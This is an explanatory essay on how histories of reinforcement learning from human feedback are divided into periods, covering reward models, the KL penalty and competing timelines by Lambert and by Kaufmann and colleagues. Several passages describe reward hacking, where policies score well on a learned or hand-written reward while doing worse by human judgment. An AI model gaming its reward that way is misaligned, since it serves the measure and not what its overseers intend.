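# How the history of learning from human feedback has been divided into periods, and what each version leaves out

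## Background: how machines learn from human judgments, and what a periodization decides

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. Usually, a person compares two attempts at a task and picks the better one. After hundreds or thousands of these choices, the system produces attempts that people tend to prefer. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to language models. It became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI credited it in the announcement of ChatGPT.

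Histories of learning from human feedback disagree about when the method began, which events changed it, and whether its period is already over. Much of the disagreement comes from decisions historians make before looking at any dates, and those decisions are hard to follow without knowing the parts of the method.

### Policies, rewards, and why a reward is hard to write down

Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a system by trial and error to obtain as much reward as possible. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates this with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each moment, the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The rule for choosing "on" or "off" based on the temperature is called the policy, and the rule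 for assigning rewards is called the reward function. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, training increases the probability of choices that led to reward, and the policy settles into heating the room when it is cold. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters.

The designer specifies what the system should do entirely through the reward function. This works for a thermostat because a thermometer measures the one thing the designer cares about. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to express "a clean table" in those terms. A designer can write an approximate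 reward, but the robot will often find behavior that scores well on it without doing what the designer wanted.

Summaries of text raise the same difficulty. The standard automatic score, ROUGE, measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) checked how often ROUGE scores matched their human labelers' judgments about which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better. They matched about 57% of the time for summaries from models that had only learned to imitate human-written ones, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for summaries from a model that had learned from human feedback. ROUGE thus stopped being informative as the summaries got better. Training by imitation alone also has a weakness, because its objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing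 a slightly different synonym.

A person could instead demonstrate the task. Inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL), for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000, infers a reward function from observed behavior, usually demonstrations. But a demonstration requires someone who can do the task. Few people can steer a many-jointed robot with a body unlike their own, though most can tell whether it has done a backflip. RLHF relies on people's ability to recognize good behavior that they can't produce themselves.

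### From comparisons to a trained policy

Having a person give every reward would take far too much time, because RL may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict how good people would find a behavior. The reward model learns from a modest number of human judgments and then supplies the policy's rewards in place of a person. They estimate that this cut the amount of human interaction by a factor of roughly a thousand.

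The procedure starts with pairs of behaviors. In the 2017 version these were video clips one or two seconds long; for a language model they are two answers to the same prompt. The person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. Pairs that can't be compared are dropped from the data. Asking for comparisons rather than marks out of ten was a practical decision, because Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had the same problem with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They had labelers choose the best of four continuations at a time, which spread the effort of reading each prompt over more continuations.

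Next comes the fitting of the reward model. People disagree, even when they know the task well: the researchers on the summarization project agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. So the reward model's scores have to yield a probability that a person will prefer one option, and the usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons:

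P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^−1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts a person will choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference. Chess ratings work in much the same way, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

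Training then penalizes the reward model for each comparison by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the person picked A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person picked B, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training pulls the two scores closer together or reverses their order. Over all the comparisons, the reward model ends up with the scores that best fit people's choices. A video clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards over all its moments.

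The plain formula implies that people almost never make mistakes when one option is far better, but a distracted person can press the wrong button however obvious the right answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random. For scores of 2 and 1, this barely changes the prediction, from 73% to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 71%. The change matters more when the scores are far apart. With a gap of 10 points, the plain formula gives more than 99.99%, while the corrected one can never go above 95%. As a result, a single careless click distorts the scores much less.

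The last step is ordinary RL, with the reward model's score replacing a hand-written reward. In the 2017 system, all the steps ran at once. People kept judging new clips from the policy as it improved, and the reward model kept learning from their judgments. If the reward model had seen only early behavior, the policy could learn the wrong behavior. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never tried to score. Later work on language models mostly collected labels in large batches instead, which made their quality easier to check.

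### What the KL penalty is for

A language model does not start from random behavior. It has already learned to write fluent text, and RL can destroy that. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a cost from the reward, following earlier work by Natasha Jaques and co-authors:

adjusted reward = reward model's score − β × log(probability of the answer under the trained model / probability under the original model)

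On average, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, so the deduction is called the KL penalty. The number β sets its strength. If training makes a summary 100 times as likely as it was under the original model, the natural logarithm is about 4.6. With β at 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news articles, the summary loses 0.46 points. The reward model has to score it at least that much higher than the alternatives for the change to be worthwhile.

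The main purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy producing text that the reward model can judge. A reward model is trained on a limited range of text, and its scores mean little outside that range. Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated this by training a series of models with progressively weaker penalties. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries. With more training, people liked the summaries less even though the predicted scores kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The penalty also keeps the policy from giving only a few stock answers. In the 2019 experiments on writing style, labelers judged only whether a passage was cheerful or vivid, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

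Training a model on human judgments cannot correct flaws in those judgments. The 2019 summarizers mostly copied whole sentences from the source, apparently because hurried labelers favored copied sentences, which they could check quickly.

### Three overlapping names

Preference-based RL is RL from comparisons or rankings of behaviors, and the research literature has used the name since about 2011. In RLHF, the reward comes from human judgments, usually through a reward model. In RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether a program passes its tests.

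The boundary between the first two terms is unclear. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) treat RLHF as the wider category, which includes corrections, numerical scores and comments in ordinary language as well as comparisons, but they present this as their own reading of how people use the terms. They trace the name RLHF to papers from 2021 and 2022, several years after the experiments that most people now cite for it. Lambert and colleagues coined the term RLVR later, in autumn 2024, in their work on Tülu 3, a set of openly documented language models. Both RLHF and RLVR now belong to post-training, which covers all training of a language model after it has learned to predict text.

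### The four choices behind a periodization

To periodize a history is to divide it into periods by choosing a beginning, turning points and an end. The historian must first decide what the history covers, and for RLHF this decision shapes the story more than any date. Kaufmann and colleagues concentrate on work in which a reward model is the only source of information about the goal, and in which people give feedback during training without having to be constantly present. This scope excludes pure inverse RL and makes a marginal case of TAMER, a 2009 system by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in which a human trainer scored an agent's actions.

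Other definitions include or exclude different methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model, so a historian whose definition requires a reward model has to treat one of the most popular recent techniques as a departure. A historian who cares about learning from comparisons more than about RL will want to include Thorsten Joachims's 2002 work on ranking search results by what users click. Including it has some support, since Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward modeling to research on ranking.

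It is difficult to choose where the history begins because the method's parts differ so much in age. The formula dates from 1952. Charles Isbell and co-authors had an agent learning from rewards that people gave it by 2001. Two groups, one led by Riad Akrour and the other by Weiwei Cheng, independently introduced preference-based RL in 2011. Researchers added deep neural networks on a large scale in 2017 and pretrained language models in 2019. A history could start at any of these dates, but each would support a different kind of claim. Starting in 1952 shows that a component is old, which nobody disputes, but leaves open whether anyone before the 2000s thought of training a machine with it. An early work may also resemble a later one without having influenced it, so a lineage, the chain of earlier works that a history presents as a method's ancestors, needs some evidence of contact as well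 as likeness.

Which events count as turning points depends on the kind of change the historian is tracking. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's papers of 2012 and 2014, and that their key contribution was scaling it up to deep networks and much more complex behavior. That year is therefore a turning point in what the method could accomplish, though a history of ideas could almost skip it. The contrast is sharper for ChatGPT, which divides the history in two if judged by public attention but was barely a change in technique. OpenAI said that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, its instruction-following model from earlier in 2022, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

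The choice of where to end a history shapes the whole account, because writers select earlier work by what it led to. If the history ends with ChatGPT, the works that matter are those that brought human preferences to language models. If it ends with DeepSeek R1, the 2025 model that made RLVR famous as a way to train step-by-step reasoning, RL on game scores and other automatic rewards becomes central, and human feedback starts to look like an interlude. R1 isn't a natural endpoint either, since Lambert, in a text dated November 2026, describes still newer recipes that train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one.

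### Principal works by date

| Year | Work | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Bradley and Terry | Formula for estimating scores from paired comparisons |
| 2000 | Ng and Russell | Algorithms for inverse RL |
| 2001 | Isbell and co-authors | Agent that learns from rewards given by people |
| 2002 | Joachims | Search ranking learned from users' clicks |
| 2009 | Knox and Stone (TAMER) | Agent that learns from a human trainer's scores |
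| 2011 | Akrour and co-authors; Cheng and co-authors | Preference-based RL |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Human comparisons combined with deep RL |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Reward model and KL penalty for pretrained language models |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Summarization from human comparisons |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | Instruction following from human feedback |
| 2022 | ChatGPT | Public chat assistant trained with RLHF |
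| 2023 | DPO | Training on comparisons without a separate reward model |
| 2024 | Tülu 3 | The name RLVR, within an open post-training recipe |
| 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Large-scale RLVR for reasoning |

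## Published histories and where they draw their lines

The main written histories of RLHF are short, and each was written for another purpose. Nathan Lambert needed an early chapter for a textbook, and Timo Kaufmann, Paul Weng, Viktor Bengs and Eyke Hüllermeier needed to define the scope of a survey. An earlier paper by Lambert and two co-authors examined which old ideas about human preferences had made their way into modern systems. Some of these writers also worked on the methods they describe. Lambert has trained and released many models with RLHF. Hüllermeier developed a formal framework for preference-based RL in 2012 with Weiwei Cheng and others, and the survey he co-wrote names Cheng's 2011 paper as one of the method's two starting points. The people choosing the dates had views about whose early work mattered, though that doesn't make their dates wrong.

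### Three eras on the way to ChatGPT

Lambert divides the history into three eras. In the first, which runs to 2018, RL researchers train agents using people's scores and choices. It starts with TAMER and includes the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which Lambert calls "the primary reference". The second era, from 2019 to 2022, begins when OpenAI applies the method to language models. Lambert sees "many striking similarities" between the 2019 experiments of Ziegler and colleagues and modern practice, and thinks that what has changed since is mainly the tasks and the models' abilities. Most of the other landmarks of this era are applications, such as summaries of whole books, InstructGPT, and systems that answered questions using a web browser. The third era is that of ChatGPT and starts in 2023. RLHF becomes one part of what Lambert calls preference fine-tuning, which also includes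 DPO and related methods.

The two boundaries mark different kinds of change. Lambert writes that the first era began to end when researchers proposed reward models as a way to study alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), rather than only as a tool for solving RL problems. This was a change of purpose, while the heading of the next era refers to a change of material, from games and robots to language. The two changes happened close together, so the division works, but the change of purpose is hard to date to 2018 because Christiano and colleagues had already presented their 2017 method as a step towards addressing misalignment between people's values and the objectives of RL systems. The later boundary marks the arrival of a product, and the technique hardly changed at that point.

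Lambert describes the chapter as "intentionally focused on recent work that led to ChatGPT" and refers readers who want a fuller list to a survey. In the 2026 Manning edition, where the chapter is titled *A Tiny History of RLHF*, Lambert adds that the history is meant to show how recently researchers formalized these techniques and how much of the documentation is still in academic papers. With that aim, Lambert has little reason to dwell on the decade before 2017, and in the 2025 text goes from TAMER to the 2017 paper without naming the 2011 papers by Akrour's and Cheng's groups.

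The chapter has changed little between editions. It was titled "Key Related Works" in the 2025 text and still had that title in the contents list of February 2026. By the end of 2026 it was called a "history", but it kept the same three eras and the same caveat. Lambert also corrected the date of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, from 2018 in the 2025 text to 2019 in the edition of 29 November 2026.

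The November 2026 edition repeats another error from 2025, when Lambert introduced COACH, a method in which a trainer's praise and criticism adjust an agent's behavior directly, as "concurrent or soon after work" to TAMER. TAMER dates from 2008 and 2009, but the COACH preprint appeared about eight years later, in January 2017, and Kaufmann and colleagues rightly call it "the later COACH". The wrong date makes research with human trainers look like an early episode that was over well before 2017. In fact, one of its best-known methods came out only about five months before the paper that Lambert treats as the main reference, so the two lines of work overlapped. Lambert's summary of that paper also mentions only comparisons between Atari trajectories, though the experiments covered eight simulated robotics tasks as well as seven Atari games.

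### Two independent papers in 2011

Kaufmann and colleagues begin earlier and define RLHF more strictly. They trace RLHF "in its modern guise" to preference-based RL, which the groups around Akrour and Cheng introduced independently in 2011. They also mention older work in which people rewarded an agent (Isbell and co-authors, 2001), advised it on its actions (Maclin and co-authors, 2005), or criticized its actions (Judah and co-authors, 2010). They treat these as early methods because the agents learned directly from the feedback, while the survey covers systems that infer an objective from human feedback and then pursue it. The new idea in 2011 was that feedback could be qualitative, so a person could say which of two behaviors was better, or which of two actions was better in a given situation, without supplying a number.

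This origin fits awkwardly with the survey's own broad definition of RLHF, which covers numerical scores as well as comparisons. By that definition, Isbell's 2001 agent already used RLHF, because people gave it numerical rewards. RLHF begins in 2011 only if the system must also infer the objective indirectly, and that condition comes from the survey's scope rather than from the meaning of the term.

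One requirement of that scope is that people give feedback interactively, during training. This excludes pure inverse RL, because its demonstrations usually arrive before training starts, but includes systems that begin with inverse RL and then let people improve the result. The scope also excludes methods that only add human hints to an already written reward.

These tests fit the robots and games of 2017 better than they fit language models. Kaufmann and colleagues say their main focus is control problems, not language models. The language work collects labels in large batches, which is less interactive than having a person judge new clips while the agent keeps learning. A reader who applied the interactivity test strictly might readily include the 2017 system but doubt whether some of the models that made the name famous qualify.

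Kaufmann and colleagues also leave most work from before 2017 to what they call the last comparable survey, *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, published in 2017 by Christian Wirth, Riad Akrour, Gerhard Neumann and Johannes Fürnkranz. Wirth and colleagues counted two approaches as preference-based RL: learning a reward from preferences and then training on it, and adjusting the policy directly from preferences. Together, the two surveys give a fairly continuous history from 2011 onward. The boundary between them falls in 2017 because Wirth and colleagues finished then, but the Christiano paper also dates from that year, so a reader could easily mistake the boundary between the surveys for a break in the subject.

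The older survey bears on Lambert's claim that researchers formalized these techniques only recently. The claim holds for the language-model recipe, but it dates the formalization of learning from comparisons in general about seven years too late. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier, Cheng and Sang-Hyeun Park published their formal framework in 2012, and Wirth and Fürnkranz published a preliminary survey in 2013. By the time deep networks arrived, preference-based RL had a name, a mathematical statement of its problem and enough literature to review.

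### From "preferences" to "feedback"

Kaufmann and colleagues also describe how the name changed from preference-based RL to RLHF. In 2021 and 2022, Askell and co-authors at Anthropic, and then OpenAI in its InstructGPT paper and ChatGPT announcement, used RLHF for what was at first the same idea, learning behavior from relative judgments. The two terms then diverged in meaning. Researchers tend to say RLHF when a system has a reward model and deep networks, and preference-based RL when it learns a policy directly in a more traditional setting. Jeon and co-authors went further in 2020 and described preference-based RL as limited to direct policy learning, which contradicts how Wirth and colleagues used the term in 2017.

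Kaufmann and colleagues wrongly say that Christiano and colleagues "themselves are using the term PbRL", short for preference-based RL, in the 2017 paper that is now the standard citation for RLHF. They offer this as evidence that the names overlap. The phrase "preference-based reinforcement learning" occurs in that paper only in the reference list, in the titles of other people's papers. In their own text, Christiano and colleagues write of "reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings", of learning from preferences rather than absolute reward values, and, repeatedly, of human feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues are right that Christiano and colleagues knew the preference-based literature and placed their work in relation to it. But the mistake makes Christiano and colleagues look like members of that research community who later acquired a new label, when they had never adopted the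 community's label.

Lambert's chapter on preferences in the Manning edition gives a different older name for RLHF, "reinforcement learning from human preferences", which almost exactly matches the title of the 2017 paper. Both accounts can be right, because they follow different groups. Academic researchers in Europe had been saying "preference-based RL" for years, while OpenAI's titles used "preferences" in 2017 and 2019, then "feedback" in 2020 with the paper on summarization by Stiennon and colleagues. Both words had been in use from the start, since OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the public announcement of the Christiano paper, has "preferences" in its title and "human feedback" in its text. The name became broader before the practice did, as the data described as "feedback" were still comparisons.

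In 2016 Christiano proposed a third name, "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", for the case where an agent gets feedback on only part of its experience. The name would have suited the experiments that followed in one respect, because people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions. But according to Kaufmann and colleagues, the early discussions of it were about absolute scores rather than comparisons, and researchers now seldom use it.

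Names affect where a history starts because people search by name. Someone who searches paper titles and abstracts for "RLHF" will find a method that seems to begin around 2021, with the 2017 paper as an earlier source that later papers cite. Someone who searches for "preference-based reinforcement learning" will find work going back to 2011 but may miss the 2017 paper, and neither search would find Isbell's work.

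### From the Port-Royal Logic to the reward model

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) gives the longest history. Its main line starts in 1662 with the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French handbook of reasoning that advised readers to weigh a good or an evil together with its probability. By that rule, a 30% chance of a good worth 10 counts for 3, and a 90% chance of a good worth 4 counts for 3.6, so the smaller good is the better choice. Jeremy Bentham later argued that people could weigh everything in life this way. Lambert and colleagues consider Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability*, published in 1931, the first quantitative application of these ideas.

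A separate line leads to RL. The word "reward" comes from experiments on animal behavior by psychologists such as Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner. The mathematics comes from the control of machines, above all from Richard Bellman's work of the 1950s. Bellman's equation defines how good a situation is by looking one step ahead:

value of a situation = the largest available (reward now + γ × value of the next situation)

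The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If the best action brings a reward of 1 and leads to a situation worth 10, and γ is 0.9, the present situation is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Engineers applied the equation to problems where the reward was a fixed fact about the world, such as the energy a machine consumes.

Lambert and colleagues examine what researchers took for granted when they applied these tools to human preferences. They separate assumptions, which a field states openly, from presumptions, which practitioners act on without stating them. One assumption is that human preferences exist, an idea they trace back to Aristotle's *Topics*. Others are that any preference can be measured and that a higher reward score means better behavior. The presumptions include that choices between pairs are an adequate basis for human values, that one model can represent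 many people by pooling their choices, and that preferences are stable enough for training.

A history this long is useful because it shows that some engineering choices that look settled are still open questions. Bellman's framework requires the same action in the same situation to earn the same reward. A person who labels hundreds of answers may judge the last ones differently from the first, yet the training procedure treats every label as independent. The assumption that people already have preferences to measure is also questionable. For about sixty years, behavioral scientists have documented people giving answers on matters where they hold no real opinion, or forming a preference on the spot from cues in the question.

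Pooling several people's preferences can produce a cycle that a reward model cannot represent. Suppose three labelers rank answers A, B and C. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Each labeler is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. A reward model has to give each answer a single score, and no three scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the model predicts 50% for every pair, although the labelers split 67 to 33 each time. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic conditions of fairness. Lambert and colleagues cite this result, and Lambert features it prominently in the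 RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from 2026, alongside Amartya Sen's point that what people choose and what they prefer are different things.

The long history is much weaker as an explanation of events. The line from 1662 to Bellman doesn't explain why two groups learned from comparisons in 2011, or why the method reached deep networks in 2017 rather than five years earlier or later. The same thinkers' ideas also underlie chess programs, insurance pricing and the control of power stations, so they can't explain what sets RLHF apart from those. Influence is also hard to establish. In their timeline, Lambert and colleagues distinguish continuous development of a technology from links that are only motivational or conceptual, and they say they did not set out to write a survey. The 2017 paper cites Bradley and Terry, but not Bentham, Ramsey or Bellman.

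Some of the inherited theory also matters less for language models than the story suggests. As Lambert explains in the textbook, RLHF usually gives one score to a whole answer and sets γ to 1, and the answer does not affect the next prompt. Bellman's equation was meant to weigh present rewards against later ones, but in this setup there is no later reward. Inverse RL is a closer ancestor. Lambert and colleagues observe that the RLHF literature makes little mention of it, and they attribute this to the engineering path by which a stable method emerged. That may be true of the language-model papers they had in mind, but Christiano and colleagues discuss inverse RL on the first page of the 2017 paper and describe their own method as a special case of a cooperative version of it.

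Lambert has kept both histories but changed their order. In November 2024 the philosophical one was chapter 2 in the web edition of the book, *The Basics of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where Lambert described RLHF as the meeting of three areas: the study of preferences, optimal control together with RL, and deep learning. It later moved to chapter 5, and in 2026 to chapter 10, while the three eras took over chapter 2. Lambert thus starts the story in about 2008 when explaining where the recipe comes from, and in 1662 when examining whether its premises are sound.

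### Shorter and newer versions

A general reference work is likely to give a shorter history of RLHF. In this version, most earlier attempts to use human feedback were narrow and broke down on harder tasks, or struggled with sparse or noisy rewards. The 2017 work laid the foundation by needing only a practical amount of feedback. OpenAI's 2019 paper on continuing and summarizing text introduced the algorithm "as used today", and InstructGPT made it popular.

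The criterion here is success at scale, which gives clear dates but judges early systems by tasks their designers never attempted. TAMER handled the small problems that Knox and Stone gave it, and the fact that it did not play Atari games is weak evidence that the idea was unsound. The phrase "as used today" is also out of date, because labs now combine several training methods where the 2019 recipe had one.

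The RLHF chapter of a recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), orders its topics roughly as a short history. It goes from hand-written rewards to learned preferences, then to a "canonical" pipeline for language models, and then to feedback from AI systems and DPO. The turning point is when a learned model replaces the hand-written reward function. An agent like Isbell's doesn't fit naturally into this scheme because it took its rewards directly from people, with neither a hand-written reward nor a model that learned to predict one. The book's subtitle ends with "Reasoning Models", which makes RLHF a stage on the way to those models, much as Lambert's chapter makes the robots and games a stage on the way to ChatGPT.

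| History | Starts with | Main turning points | Criterion | Leaves out or plays down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert's three eras | TAMER, 2008–09 | Language models in 2019, ChatGPT | Led to ChatGPT | The 2011 papers |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Akrour and Cheng, 2011 | The names of 2021–22 | Reward inferred from interactive feedback | Pure inverse RL, direct human rewards |
| Lambert and colleagues | *Port-Royal Logic*, 1662 | Ramsey, Bellman, deep learning | Source of an inherited assumption | Why the method appeared when it did |
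| General reference version | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Text in 2019, InstructGPT | Worked at scale | Small early systems |

### One set of works, several starting years

Applying different criteria to the same works shows how much of the disagreement comes from the criteria alone. The minimum criterion is that an artificial agent learns how to behave from people's judgments of its behavior. Stricter definitions add one or more of four requirements: that the judgments are comparisons, that the system learns a reward model, that it uses a deep network, and that it is a language model.

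| Year | Work | Comparisons | Reward model | Deep network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Isbell and co-authors | No | No | No | No |
| 2009 | TAMER | No | Yes | No | No |
| 2011 | Akrour and co-authors; Cheng and co-authors | Yes | Arguably | No | No |
| 2012 | Akrour and co-authors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
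| 2023 | DPO | Yes | Not a separate one | Yes | Yes |

The starting year of the history depends on what the definition requires, and ranges from 2001 to 2019. With the minimum alone, the history starts in 2001. Requiring comparisons moves the start to 2011. Also requiring a reward model moves it to 2012, the date of the first of the two Akrour papers whose basic approach Christiano and colleagues say they followed. A generous reader could keep 2011, since Kaufmann and colleagues describe that year's idea as inferring an objective from preferences. Adding a deep network moves the start to 2017, and adding a language model moves it to 2019.

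Adding a requirement can only leave the starting year unchanged or make it later, because every work that meets the longer list of requirements also meets the shorter one. The size of the shift depends on what is already on the list. Among these works, requiring only a reward model puts the start at 2009, only comparisons at 2011, only a deep network at 2017, and only a language model at 2019. Requiring all four also gives 2019. Dropping the language model moves the start back to 2017, but dropping any one of the other three leaves it at 2019. A historian who requires a language model has therefore already set the date, whatever the other requirements add to the definition.

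Which work came first also depends on how each test is worded. Ziegler and colleagues had labelers pick the best of four texts, so if "comparison" means a choice between two, Stiennon and colleagues were the first to meet every test, in 2020. If "language model" is loosened to "a system that uses language", one candidate is the work Hiroaki Sugiyama and co-authors published in 2012 on controlling dialogue with a form of inverse RL based on preferences. "Human" is ambiguous as well. In 2012, Aaron Wilson and co-authors designed a method for learning from choices between short stretches of behavior. Christiano and colleagues closely modeled their way of asking for judgments on it, but they point out that nobody had tested Wilson's method with real people; a simulated judge gave the answers. Whether a history includes Wilson's paper therefore depends on whether it traces the design of the questions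 or experiments with people.

TAMER's yes in the table depends on who is describing the system. Lambert writes that it learned a reward model, and Christiano and colleagues say it learned a reward function from ratings. Kaufmann and colleagues say it treated a trainer's feedback as samples of the optimal action-value function, which is the total future reward to expect from an action if the agent behaves as well as possible afterwards. On their reading, the trainer is already judging long-term consequences, so the agent learns something closer to a guide for choosing actions than to a reward it still has to optimize. That reading moves the earliest date for a learned reward model from 2009 to 2011 or 2012.

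The minimum condition is also a choice. Without the requirement that an agent learns to act, Joachims's 2002 work on ranking search results by clicks would meet the requirements for comparisons and a learned score, a decade before Akrour's 2012 paper. Systems from the 2000s that let people guide the design of images by picking the ones they liked might also qualify. Christiano and colleagues cite one of them, Picbreeder, as an earlier use of human preferences outside RL.

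The table also shows a weakness in Lambert's three eras, which open with TAMER and leave out Akrour's 2012 paper. TAMER passes one of the four tests, while Akrour's paper passes two, including the use of comparisons, which ChatGPT's training relied on. If early works were chosen for their likeness to ChatGPT, Akrour's paper would belong in the history more than TAMER does. Lambert's choice needs some other justification, such as evidence that the people who built the later systems took more from Knox and Stone than from Akrour.

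## What the landmark papers cite as their ancestors

The papers on the later systems offer little support for Lambert's decision to start the history with TAMER. In 2017, Christiano and five colleagues named Akrour's papers as the basis of their approach and described TAMER as less similar to it. In 2019, three of the six published work on language models with new co-authors and cited neither Akrour's papers nor TAMER.

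Six papers show how the cited ancestors changed. After the 2017 paper, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined people's comparisons with recordings of expert play in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. The language-model papers by Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020) followed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a chat assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

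The table shows which kinds of earlier work each group cites. One column covers bandits, which are learning problems where each choice is a single step and the learner sees only the result of the option it chose. Another covers learning to rank, which means training a system to put items, usually search results, in the best order.

| Paper | Preference-based RL before 2017 | Human trainers (TAMER, COACH) | Inverse RL | Bandits | Learning to rank | RL for language tasks |
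|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Two works |
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | No | No | No | In two titles | No | Yes |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | No | No | No | In three titles | Yes | Yes |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | No | No | No | In one title | No | Yes |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | No | No | No | No | No | Only since 2019 |

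The entries under bandits refer to cited papers on translating, parsing or summarizing text that have "bandit" in their titles. None of the six groups cites bandit theory itself. The cited ancestors change most sharply between 2018 and 2019, from agents that learned from people to systems that produced language.

### "The same basic approach"

Christiano and colleagues (2017) cite ten earlier works on RL from human ratings or rankings and two more on learning from preferences. They compare their work most closely with Akrour's papers of 2012 and 2014. Akrour's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom, and the reward could be a weighted sum of hand-defined features. Christiano's simulated robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and nobody defined features for the Atari games. Akrour's group had also asked people to compare whole trajectories, while Christiano's group used short clips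 and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) distinguishes itself from earlier work mainly by scale. It acknowledges that the basic approach "has been considered previously" and claims to provide the first evidence that it scales economically to state-of-the-art RL systems. It estimates that training an Atari agent cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labeling at the US minimum wage. Besides the older literature that supplied the idea, it cites inverse RL and imitation learning papers from 2016 and 2017 as part of a recent trend of scaling up reward learning, in which deep learning had made similar ideas practical.

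Christiano and colleagues give less credit to earlier work with human trainers. In COACH, and in a 2011 system by Patrick Pilarski and co-authors, the agent learns only while a trainer is giving feedback. They thought this infeasible for games that take thousands of hours of experience to learn. They accept that TAMER learned a reward function, but say it did so in much simpler settings, where an agent could learn the desired behavior fairly quickly.

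This is the most direct evidence on Lambert's starting point because it comes from the people who designed the 2017 system, but it isn't conclusive. Researchers have to show reviewers how their work differs from the closest earlier work, so the 2017 paper discusses Akrour at length partly because that work was the most obviously similar. Still, nothing in the 2017 paper puts TAMER ahead of Akrour.

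A year later, Ibarz and colleagues called the 2017 paper "the direct predecessor of our work". They cited Akrour's 2012 paper third in a list of nine works that ends with "and others", and left out the papers of 2011 and 2014. They also left out the two works on language from the 2017 list, Sugiyama's study of dialogue and a 2016 paper by Sida Wang, Percy Liang and Christopher Manning on learning language games. Readers could still easily find the older literature through the survey that Wirth, Akrour and others had just published, which Ibarz and colleagues cited.

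The 2018 paper also describes TAMER differently, as an example of feedback on the policy, which it distinguishes from preferences between trajectories. The earlier paper had described TAMER as learning a reward function, and Jan Leike, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei worked on both. The disagreement between Lambert and Kaufmann and colleagues over how to classify TAMER therefore has a precedent among the people who developed deep reinforcement learning from human preferences.

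### Language models get different ancestors

Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge a "long history of work learning such models from humans" but cite nothing for it. That history goes back at least to Isbell's agent of 2001, and the only sources they give at that point are three deep-learning papers from 2017 and 2018. Two paragraphs later they describe a "long literature" on RL for language tasks and cite 13 works and a survey. The oldest of the 13 dates from 2015, four years before their own paper.

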